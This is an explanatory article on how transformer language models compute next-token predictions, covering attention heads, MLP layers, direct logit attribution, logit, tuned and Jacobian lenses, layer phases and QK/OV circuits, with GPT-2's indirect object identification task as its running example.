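# How transformers predict the next token: attention heads, MLP layers and the limits of the explanation

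## What a transformer computes between prompt and next token

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, by repeatedly updating a list of numbers for each item. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now build on it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A chatbot produces its answer by computing these probabilities, picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The usual variant for this purpose is the decoder-only transformer, in which information passes only from earlier text to later text.

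Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained model's internal computations lead it to give one continuation a high probability and another a low one. If a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, a researcher can print every intermediate value it computes. But these values are unlabeled, and even a small model produces hundreds of thousands of them for a short sentence.

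One such sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A human reader expects "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used sentences of this form to study GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models that OpenAI described in 2019. They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. GPT-2 small completes this exact prompt with "Mary", according to *VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising the flow of information in transformers.

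### From text to vectors

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues built it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent sequences into longer units (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A common word therefore becomes one token and a rare word several. The example prompt consists of 14 tokens, which are 13 words and a comma.

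A space is part of the same token as the text that follows it. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, gives the example of "Hello", which has the number 15496 without a leading space and 18435 with one. Strictly, then, the expected answer in the running example is " Mary", including the space.

Each token number selects one row, a vector of 768 numbers, from a table called the embedding matrix. The model adds a vector from a second table for the token's position in the sequence, from 1 to at most 1,024. The word "to" occurs at positions 6 and 14 in the example, so these positions begin with the same token vector but different position vectors.

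The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer adds its output to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers use to exchange information.

### One layer: two additions

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Let x be the residual vector at one position, and X the residual vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The layer then computes

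x′ = x + head₁(X) + head₂(X) + … + head₁₂(X)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Program code usually joins the results of the twelve heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same result as the sum above, so a researcher may treat the heads as separate units that work side by side.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions into the current one. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one, mixes information from the positions in the prompt according to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. The causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. At the second "John", position 10, a head can therefore use information from the first ten positions, including "Mary" and the first "John", but not from "gave" or anything after it. At the final "to",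 it can use information from all fourteen.

Because the mask stops each position from receiving information from later positions, the model can predict the next token at every position at once during training and learn from each prediction. When the model runs on the example, it also predicts what follows "When Mary and John". That prediction isn't needed, but at position 14, heads in later layers can read the vectors used to make it.

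An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, which gives 3,072 numbers, one for each neuron. Each number passes through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. A second matrix turns the 3,072 results back into 768 numbers. Without GELU, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. Some newer models use gated MLPs, or mixtures of experts that run only a few of many MLPs for each token.

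The update rule leaves out one operation. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, and once more after the last layer, GPT-2 normalises the vector: it subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The heads and MLPs work on this normalised copy, while the residual stream itself keeps its original values. Most of the operation is harmless to an explanation. As Elhage and colleagues point out, everything except the division by a changing number can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. (The pseudocode in the appendix of Wang and colleagues feeds the MLP with the attention output alone. This conflicts with their own text, which correctly has the MLP read the normalised residual stream.)

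### Only attention moves information between positions

In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe attention as communication between positions and the MLP as a network that runs on each position independently. Normalisation also works on one position at a time.

Without attention heads, the model could distinguish the two occurrences of "to" only by their positions. The MLPs would still transform the vector at position 14, but the result would depend only on the token "to" and the number 14, so the model could not use earlier words to favour a name after "gave a drink to". Elhage and colleagues analyse the extreme case, a model with no layers at all, which can at best reproduce how often one token follows another in its training text.

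So if "Mary" gets a high score because Mary appears in the sentence, at least one head must have moved information from position 2 towards position 14, either directly or through positions in between. We can conclude this without an experiment, but it doesn't establish which heads moved the information, what exactly they moved, or what the MLPs did with it along the way.

### Dimensions and parameters

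| GPT-2 small | |
|---|---|
| Layers | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 |
| Length of the residual vector | 768 |
| Length of the vector inside one head | 64 |
| Neurons per MLP layer | 3,072 |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens |

With these sizes, the MLP holds two thirds of the layer's parameters. Each attention head has four matrices. Three take the 768 numbers down to 64, and the fourth goes from 64 back to 768, so each matrix has 768 × 64 = 49,152 entries. The twelve heads together have 2,359,296 parameters, or 4 × 768². The MLP has two matrices of 768 × 3,072 entries, which together have 4,718,592 parameters, or 8 × 768². The MLP's share is the same in any transformer of this plain type whose MLP is four times as wide as its residual stream and whose heads together are as wide as the stream.

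Giles Thomas' *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* counts 124,439,808 parameters in GPT-2 small, including 28.3 million in attention, 56.7 million in the MLPs and 38.6 million in the token embeddings. The figure of 117 million in Radford and colleagues' table is too low. The MLPs hold about 46% of this 124 million total, because the embedding table takes up so much of a small model. The embedding table takes up a smaller share of large models because its size grows in proportion to the width of the residual stream, while the size of a layer grows with the square of the width.

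Elhage and colleagues analyzed almost only attention. They estimate that such an analysis covers less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters, because MLP layers hold two-thirds of them and many attention heads also interact with MLPs.

### From the last vector to a word

After the twelfth layer, the model uses only the vector at position 14 to predict the next token. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the normalised vector and that token's column, which means the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. GPT-2 uses the same numbers for unembedding as for embedding, so this matrix adds no parameters.

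The softmax function turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, this difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as "John".

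The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was 49%. A sentence at both averages would give "John" about 1.4% and leave half of the probability to all the other tokens, since "gave a drink to" can also continue with "the" or "his". The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, so it counts a sentence as correct even when a third token has the highest score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, but the two figures need not conflict if the scoring rules or the sentences differ.

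The transformer outputs probabilities, and a sampling procedure then picks the token. It can take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them. OpenAI's early instructions for GPT-2, in a copy on DagsHub, include a sample command with a temperature of 0.7 and a "top k" of 40. Dividing all logits by this temperature before the softmax widens the average gap between "Mary" and "John" from 3.56 to 5.09, which raises the odds for "Mary" over "John" from 35 to about 160. The top k setting discards all but the 40 highest-scoring tokens. An explanation of why a model "chose" a word has to explain the logits, because the rest is a fixed rule and possibly a random draw.

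### Architecture and algorithm

The architecture description so far is complete for GPT-2, and anyone can carry out the steps to get the model's exact output. But the same description also fits a model with random weights, which would continue the sentence with gibberish. Whatever makes GPT-2 predict "Mary" is in the values of its 124 million parameters. Training repeatedly adjusted those values to make the actual next token in about 8 million web documents more probable, without any programmer writing a rule about indirect objects.

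Elhage and colleagues compare recovering such rules from a model's weights to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. For a toy model with one attention layer and no MLPs, they could write out how each token, when a head attends to it, changes the score of every possible next token. The table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. In their view, no mystery remains about that model's algorithm, but the model contains far too much for a person to hold in mind.

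A short rule that gives the right answers is easier to find, but those answers don't prove that the model follows it. "Repeat the first name in the sentence" gives "Mary" in the running example but fails when the sentence begins "When John and Mary". Wang and colleagues used both orders, so the 99.3% they report rules it out. They propose a different procedure: find all the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. But "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" gives the same answer on every one of their sentences, so deciding between the two requires looking at what happens inside the model.

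A mechanistic explanation therefore identifies the parts of the model that produce a behaviour, describes what each part reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, and predicts how the output changes when someone alters or removes a part. If a certain head copies "Mary" to the last position, then replacing that head's output with its average over sentences with other names should shrink the lead of "Mary" over "John". Software makes such interventions easy. *Transformer Lens*, the manual for the open-source TransformerLens library, describes how to store, edit or remove any internal value while a model runs. Wang and colleagues used such interventions to develop an explanation involving 26 of the model's 144 heads.

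The parts in such an explanation can be heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons or features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that represents something recognisable, such as "this name has occurred before".

### Which models the evidence comes from

The most detailed published explanations concern small or older models. Elhage and colleagues analyzed attention-only models with at most two layers. GPT-2 small remains a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used it in May 2026. Later work covers several open-weight models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

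The strongest models of 2026 are far larger than GPT-2, and after next-token prediction their developers train them further to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. Components have changed too. For example, *GPT NeoX 20B* explains that the open model GPT-NeoX-20B replaced GPT-2's table of position vectors with rotary embeddings, which encode the relative distance between tokens. Outsiders often don't know even the architecture of closed models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size and training method from its report on the model, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 4*.

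Researchers have to check case by case how far findings about one model apply to another. Some findings do carry over, as when Elhage and colleagues found that large models contain many attention heads of a type they had first explained in two-layer models. But the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified belong to GPT-2 small, and researchers would need to search again in a model with different weights.

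## Splitting a prediction by component and by layer

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" from the final vector at position 14. Apart from a few bias vectors that are the same for every prompt, this vector is the sum of 158 terms: a token vector, a position vector, and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs at that position. The step from this sum to the logits is almost linear, so a researcher can divide the logit of "Mary" among the terms and see which parts of the model raised it directly.

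### A logit as a sum of contributions

Call the terms c₁, c₂ and so on, and their total x. Everything in the final normalisation except the division by s, the standard deviation of x, can go into the unembedding matrix. If u(Mary) is the column for "Mary" in the adjusted matrix, then

logit(Mary) = [c₁ · u(Mary) + c₂ · u(Mary) + …] ÷ s + constant

and each term in the brackets, divided by s, is the direct contribution of one part of the model. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

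They usually apply it to the difference between two logits. With d = u(Mary) − u(John),

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = [c₁ · d + c₂ · d + …] ÷ s + constant

The softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, so a head that adds 5 to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, although it seems to contribute 5 to "Mary". Similarly, an MLP that makes names in general more likely raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, and the increase cancels in the difference between them. The difference therefore reflects only the choice between the two names. It can't explain why the model expects a name at all, which one would study by comparing "Mary" with a word like "the".

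Here is an example with invented numbers. The residual vector has four entries instead of 768, and four parts write to the last position. The adjusted columns are u(Mary) = (3, 1, −2, −2) and u(John) = (1, 2, −2, −1).

| Part (invented) | Output | To "Mary" | To "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "to" | (0, 1, −1, 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Head A | (2, −1, 0, −1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
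| Head B | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| MLP | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The total has a standard deviation of 2, so every dot product is halved. For head A and "Mary", for example, the dot product is 2×3 − 1×1 + 0×2 + 1×2 = 7, which gives 3.5. The final logit difference of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable as "John". Most of this lead comes from head A, while head B reduces it. The MLP adds the most to the logit of "Mary", but it adds almost as much to that of "John".

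### The direct path

The first row of the table is the contribution of the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through a layer. At position 14 it starts from the vector for "to". Apart from the division by s, it adds the same amounts to the logits whatever the other tokens in the sentence are, so it can only carry statistics about which tokens tend to follow "to".

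Other parts of the model also learn which tokens follow which, and the direct path accounts for the pairs they miss. According to Elhage and colleagues, the direct path often seems to cover pairs that can't be predicted from general rules of grammar, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

GPT-2 uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding, so before the division by s, the direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" nearly the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Real text is far less symmetrical, so the heads and MLPs have to supply the asymmetry even for pairs of adjacent tokens.

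### What direct attribution misses

Direct contributions add up exactly to the logit, but they don't reliably predict the effect of removing a part. One reason is that each contribution is divided by s, which depends on all the parts. In the invented example, the MLP accounts for half of the lead of "Mary". Without the MLP, the total would be (1, 1, −1, −1), which has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by 1 gives the same vector as before, so the logits would stay at 8 and 6. Real cases are seldom this extreme, but removing any part changes s and rescales the contributions of all the others.

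A larger omission is everything that a part does through later parts. Whatever the model writes at the other thirteen positions has a direct contribution of exactly zero, yet information about "Mary" can only come from position 2. A head that marks the second "John" as a repeated name, for instance, could decide the answer if a later head reads that mark, and direct attribution would give it no credit. (Such chains, known as composition, come up in a later section.)

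Later components can also delete what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads read information from the residual stream and write its negative back, which frees up space. Direct attribution would then list a large positive contribution and a large negative one that largely cancel, so neither would explain much about the prediction.

### Reading the residual stream before the last layer

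One can also group the terms by depth. The residual vector h after some layer is the sum of everything written up to that point, and the logit lens treats it as if it were the final vector:

logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. As Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers contribute nothing. The result is a probability for every token at every layer, so a researcher can see at which layer "Mary" becomes more probable than "John".

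The logit lens reveals little about the final prediction in early layers. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) compared the lens's top token with the token that the full model finally predicts. The two agreed at about 1% of positions in the first fifth of the layers, 3–10% in the middle and 30–50% in the last fifth. Even where the lens gives a meaningless result, the vector can hold information about the answer in other directions, because only the final vector has to match the unembedding matrix.

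A readout that looks sensible can also mislead, because the remaining layers may still change the answer. Curth and colleagues gave Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. When the stories required ten steps, the logit lens gave the right answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers, but the model's output was right only 10% of the time. It often predicted a blank line of underscores instead. The researchers suspect this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained to expect.

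The tuned lens, a method from 2023, corrects for the change of directions with a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

tuned lens: softmax(W · norm(A·h + b))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This recovers far more from early layers, but some of the prediction may come from the lens itself. Even if h contained no information, training could set b so that the lens predicts the most common tokens and is often right.

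Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the first layer, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, but only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten. They interpret this as the model first predicting from general token frequency, then refining the prediction from context. The lens itself could have introduced this pattern, so they trained another one in which the most common token contributed to training updates only a thousandth as often. That token still dominated the early predictions.

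The test makes a simple training bias unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model makes a prediction that later layers correct. A lens trained to match the final output should predict common tokens wherever the vector contains little information about the next token, and the model doesn't use the lens's output.

For later layers, Gupta and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They took the residual vector from a prompt about the sentiment of a text and inserted it while Pythia-6.9B was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they inserted the vector in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it later. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens began to rank the permitted answers at the top.

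### The Jacobian lens

Another weakness of the tuned lens is that it can hide intermediate results. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs the intermediate result "spider". A lens trained to match the final output could learn to turn any trace of "spider" into "8", so a researcher would not see the intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output, and introduces the Jacobian lens as an alternative.

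A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Here it gives the change in each entry of the final residual vector for a tiny change in each entry of h. The lens uses the average of many such matrices:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens: softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Each layer has its own matrix J, averaged over a thousand prompts resembling the model's training text. Because t′ can be later than t, the lens also picks up words that the vector makes more likely further on in the text. Averaging over prompts matters because the effect of h on a single prompt depends both on which words such a vector generally promotes and on how the model uses it in that context.

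If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but in earlier ones the Jacobian lens gives readable words where the logit lens doesn't. On the spider prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This result is much stronger evidence than the readout alone, because it shows that the model uses the direction to reach its answer.

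The lens can only identify concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary. It also describes a linear, average effect, while the model's later layers are nonlinear and can process a particular prompt in an unusual way. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's readouts are mostly noise. This may be because those layers contain no such concepts or because the lens fails there.

### Three phases in eight models

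In a May 2026 study, Lombardo and colleagues also used lenses to compare how neighboring layers represent information about the next token. They trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 226 million tokens of text and code. For each layer, they selected the directions in the residual stream on which the lens's correction matrix acts most strongly. They measured the angles between these directions and the corresponding ones in the next layer, and converted the angles into a similarity score from 0 to 1. A high score means that information about the next token lies in much the same directions in both layers.

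In all eight models, the similarity rose over the early layers, stayed high for a long stretch and fell towards the end. Two breakpoints on this curve divide the model into three phases, which on average take up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of its depth. Lombardo and colleagues describe them as follows:

- *Seeding Multiplexing*: the layers write several candidates for the next token into the residual stream, in overlapping directions.
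- *Hoisting Overriding*: one candidate gradually pulls ahead of the others, while the directions that carry the prediction stay almost the same.
- *Focal Convergence*: the last layers make much larger updates, up to ten times the earlier size, and turn the leading candidate towards the directions that the unembedding matrix picks up. MLPs contribute more than heads here in all eight models.

The number of phases is partly a result of the method. The procedure cuts the curve in the middle and looks for one breakpoint in each half, so it would find three phases in almost any curve. The better evidence is that curves with a single hump fit the data well and that the breakpoints barely move when the number of selected directions changes. Lombardo and colleagues didn't alter anything inside the models, and they say their account of what each phase does is based on correlations.

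Their most striking figure is how often the lens's top candidate in the early layers is already the token the model finally predicts. Their abstract gives 20% of positions early in the first phase and 35% by its end, while their results section gives 28–33% after just the first layer. In the middle phase, the share reaches about 56%. The early figures fit those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that the model eventually replaces 60–80% of its early top guesses, so 20–40% survive.

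But a token can rank first in an early layer simply because it is common or easy to predict from the previous token, so a high early rank doesn't mean that the model has worked out the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first rank top after about five layers, while nouns, verbs and adjectives take closer to twenty. A name like "Mary" probably also takes more layers, because predicting it depends on the rest of the sentence.

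Deeper models have a longer middle phase. Across the Qwen2.5 models, each additional layer lengthened the middle phase by an average of 0.89 layers and did not lengthen the last phase. In OLMo2, each additional layer added an average of 0.62 layers to the middle phase and 0.11 to the last.

### Layer bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different points, about 38% and 92% of the way through its layers. Before 38%, the Jacobian lens shows almost nothing coherent. Between 38% and 92%, it shows abstract concepts, such as the topic of a passage or an intermediate result, which often persist over several tokens. After 92%, it shows the token the model is about to output.

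Most of the measurements behind these boundaries use the lens, so the researchers also tested for the first boundary without it. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the residual vector changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So something does change at that depth, regardless of what the lens can read in earlier layers.

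The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything. At any moment, about 25 of the lens's directions are active above chance in the middle band, and they account for at most 10% of the variance of the residual vectors.

To find out what this small part does, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the model was already likely to output next, since removing those would have damaged the answer itself.

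Even with the widest range of layers, the model performed about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding answers in a given passage. It also continued ordinary text fluently, and most of its predictions stayed the same. But its accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell from near perfect to near zero. Its performance in translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing dropped well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on grade-school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

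A similar contrast appears within a single text. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the text's language in some other form, which it uses to write the next word. This is a serious limitation of the lens for explaining next-token predictions, because a concept can appear in the readout without affecting the prediction.

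### Do late layers compute or refine?

If the top candidate is often in place well before the final layer, the later layers may only be adjusting probabilities. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Interfering with the first layer ruined the output, but otherwise the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that a middle layer doesn't depend heavily on the one immediately before it.

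One proposal divides the layers into four stages with fuzzy boundaries. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build up features of the text. From about the middle, many components together turn these features into predictions, and the last layers remove what is no longer needed.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) make a stronger claim in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They conclude that the second half of the layers refines the probabilities for the current token and doesn't produce intermediate results that other layers use. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and ten maths problems. When they skipped a layer in the first half, the outputs of later layers changed considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed those outputs much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens,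 although it mattered just as much for the current prediction.

They also tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. With 20 examples at each level, they found no effect from the difficulty of a maths problem or the number of steps in a factual question. They then trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a large one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) supports much of this, finding that the share of layers doing more than minor refinement stays about the same in larger models, on harder tasks, and in models with additional training for reasoning.

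In April 2026, Curth and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion with a more controlled task. Their family stories required two to ten steps, and every answer was a single token, whereas the earlier studies had averaged over all the tokens of longer answers. In some of the larger models, the logit lens showed plausible answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

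Curth and colleagues also changed one family relation in a story, restored the original residual vector at a single position and layer, and measured what fraction of the original logit difference came back. Models generally used more layers to combine information when the chain of relations was longer. Curth and colleagues call this evidence from pretrained models limited, but it became clearer after they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, especially when they let the models lose their general language ability. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps. A fixed use of depth therefore seems to come from how large models are trained, since the architecture allows for more.

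Late layers can compute one result from another as well as refine a prediction. The clearest example comes from applying the Jacobian lens to Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, the lens's top readout becomes 21 about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed this order by replacing internal values with those from other prompts.

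Both findings can be true. Csordás and colleagues measured how much whole vectors change and showed convincingly that late layers in Llama mostly refine. But the concepts the Jacobian lens picks up account for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Llama is similar, a step from 21 to 42 could be too small to stand out in such a measurement. The models also differ, and none of these studies applied both methods to the same model. We can infer little about a particular prediction from the average behaviour of late layers. Predicting "the" after a preposition may require hardly any of them, while a sum with three operations may require nearly all.

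## Reading one attention head

Direct attribution can show that a head at position 14 raised "Mary" above "John", but not which tokens the head drew on or why it attended to them. The head's four matrices and the steps that connect them explain both.

### From scores to output

Let xᵢ be the normalised residual vector at the position that receives information, the destination, and xⱼ the one at a position the head can read from, a source. The head multiplies these vectors by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

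qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

It then computes a score for each source, turns the scores into weights, and mixes the values:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) ÷ sum of exp(score(i, j′)) over all sources j′

output(i) = W_O · [A(i, 1) v₁ + A(i, 2) v₂ + …]

Here d is the number of entries in a query vector. In GPT-2 small d is 64, so the model divides each dot product by 8. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and without the division the softmax would often put almost all the weight on one source.

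This example uses three tokens, "Mary", "gave" and "to", each with an invented two-entry vector. W_Q turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), W_K leaves it unchanged, W_V swaps the two entries, and W_O turns (a, b) into (b, −a). The destination token is "to", whose query is (2, 0).

| Source | x | Key | q · k | Score (÷ √2) | exp | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.768 | (0, 2) |
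| "gave" | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.045 | (2, 0) |
| "to" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 0.187 | (1, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.28, 1.72). W_O turns it into (1.72, −0.28), and the head adds this to the residual stream at "to".

The mask makes no difference at the last position, because no tokens follow it. At "gave", the query is (2, −2), and its score with the later token "to" would be 0. Since exp(0) is 1, "to" would get some weight, so the mask replaces the score with −∞, whose exponential is 0.

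### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The query and the key affect the output only through their dot product, and W_V and W_O always act one after the other. The four matrices therefore combine into two:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ ÷ √d, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(i) = sum of A(i, j) · W_OV xⱼ, with W_OV = W_O W_V

Elhage and colleagues call the first the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what information the head carries over and how it writes that information. In the example, W_OV turns (a, b) into (a, −b), so the three sources supply (2, 0), (0, −2) and (1, −1). Their weighted sum, using the weights from the table, is again (1.72, −0.28).

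In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but each passes information through only 64 numbers. A head can therefore read from at most 64 of a source's 768 dimensions and write to at most 64. Code keeps the four smaller matrices separate because multiplying them out would be very inefficient.

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones. The second run doesn't use the softmax, the only nonlinear step inside a head. Each source contributes W_OV xⱼ multiplied by its recorded attention weight, so two destinations that give "Mary" the same weight receive the same vector from it. In a model without MLPs, ignoring the division in the normalisation, the logits become a linear function of the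 input tokens.

This separation holds for one run on one prompt. A different prompt changes the residual vectors, which both circuits read, so the pattern and the content change together. QK scores also can't be compared directly across destinations, because adding the same amount to every score at one destination leaves the softmax output unchanged. A score of 5 at one destination doesn't necessarily mean stronger attention than a score of 3 at another.

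### How position enters

Apart from the mask, nothing in these formulas depends on word order. If "Mary" and "gave" swapped places but kept their vectors, the output at "to" would be the same. GPT-2 solves this by adding position vectors to the residual stream, where both circuits can read them. A head can then use W_QK to attend to the previous token and W_OV to copy information about one token's position to another token.

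Rotary embeddings are now more common. In Llama models, the head applies them to the queries and keys before it computes the scores, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The head splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(φ) is a rotation by φ and θ is the angle per position, then

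R(iθ)q · R(jθ)k = q · R((j − i)θ)k

so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand in the text. Suppose θ is 30° in the example. The query at position 3 rotates by 90°, from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the key of "Mary" at position 1 rotates by 30°, from (2, 0) to (1.73, 1). Their dot product falls from 4 to 2, and it would still be 2 if ten more words came before "Mary".

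Each pair rotates by its own angle. Pairs that rotate quickly distinguish neighbouring positions, while slow ones hardly change over thousands of tokens. In effect the head has a different QK matrix for each distance, but only one OV matrix, because the values don't rotate.

In many recent models, several heads also share keys and values, which saves memory during text generation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, one for every four heads. Each head keeps its own W_Q and W_O, so it still has its own QK and OV circuits. The four heads in a group can attend to different tokens and write in different directions, but they share one value vector at each token, and none of them can carry over information that vector lacks. A researcher who replaces one key or value therefore changes four heads at once.

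### A model with one layer of heads

Elhage and colleagues studied a toy model with one attention layer, 12 heads and no MLPs. Because the heads read token embeddings directly, each QK circuit, like each OV circuit, multiplies out into a table of tokens. The QK table has a score for every pair of destination and source tokens. Together the two tables describe three-token patterns that the researchers call skip-trigrams. Each consists of a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token, and a next token that becomes more or less likely.

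One such pattern is "Israel" … "K" followed by "nes", where "K" and "nes" begin the word "Knesset". Other patterns compensate for the way the tokenizer splits words. The name " Ralph" is one token after a space, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

Most of the heads copy, which means they make a token they attend to more likely to come next. To detect this automatically, the researchers computed the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue in an OV table means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive ones. Reading the tables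 by hand led to the same conclusion.

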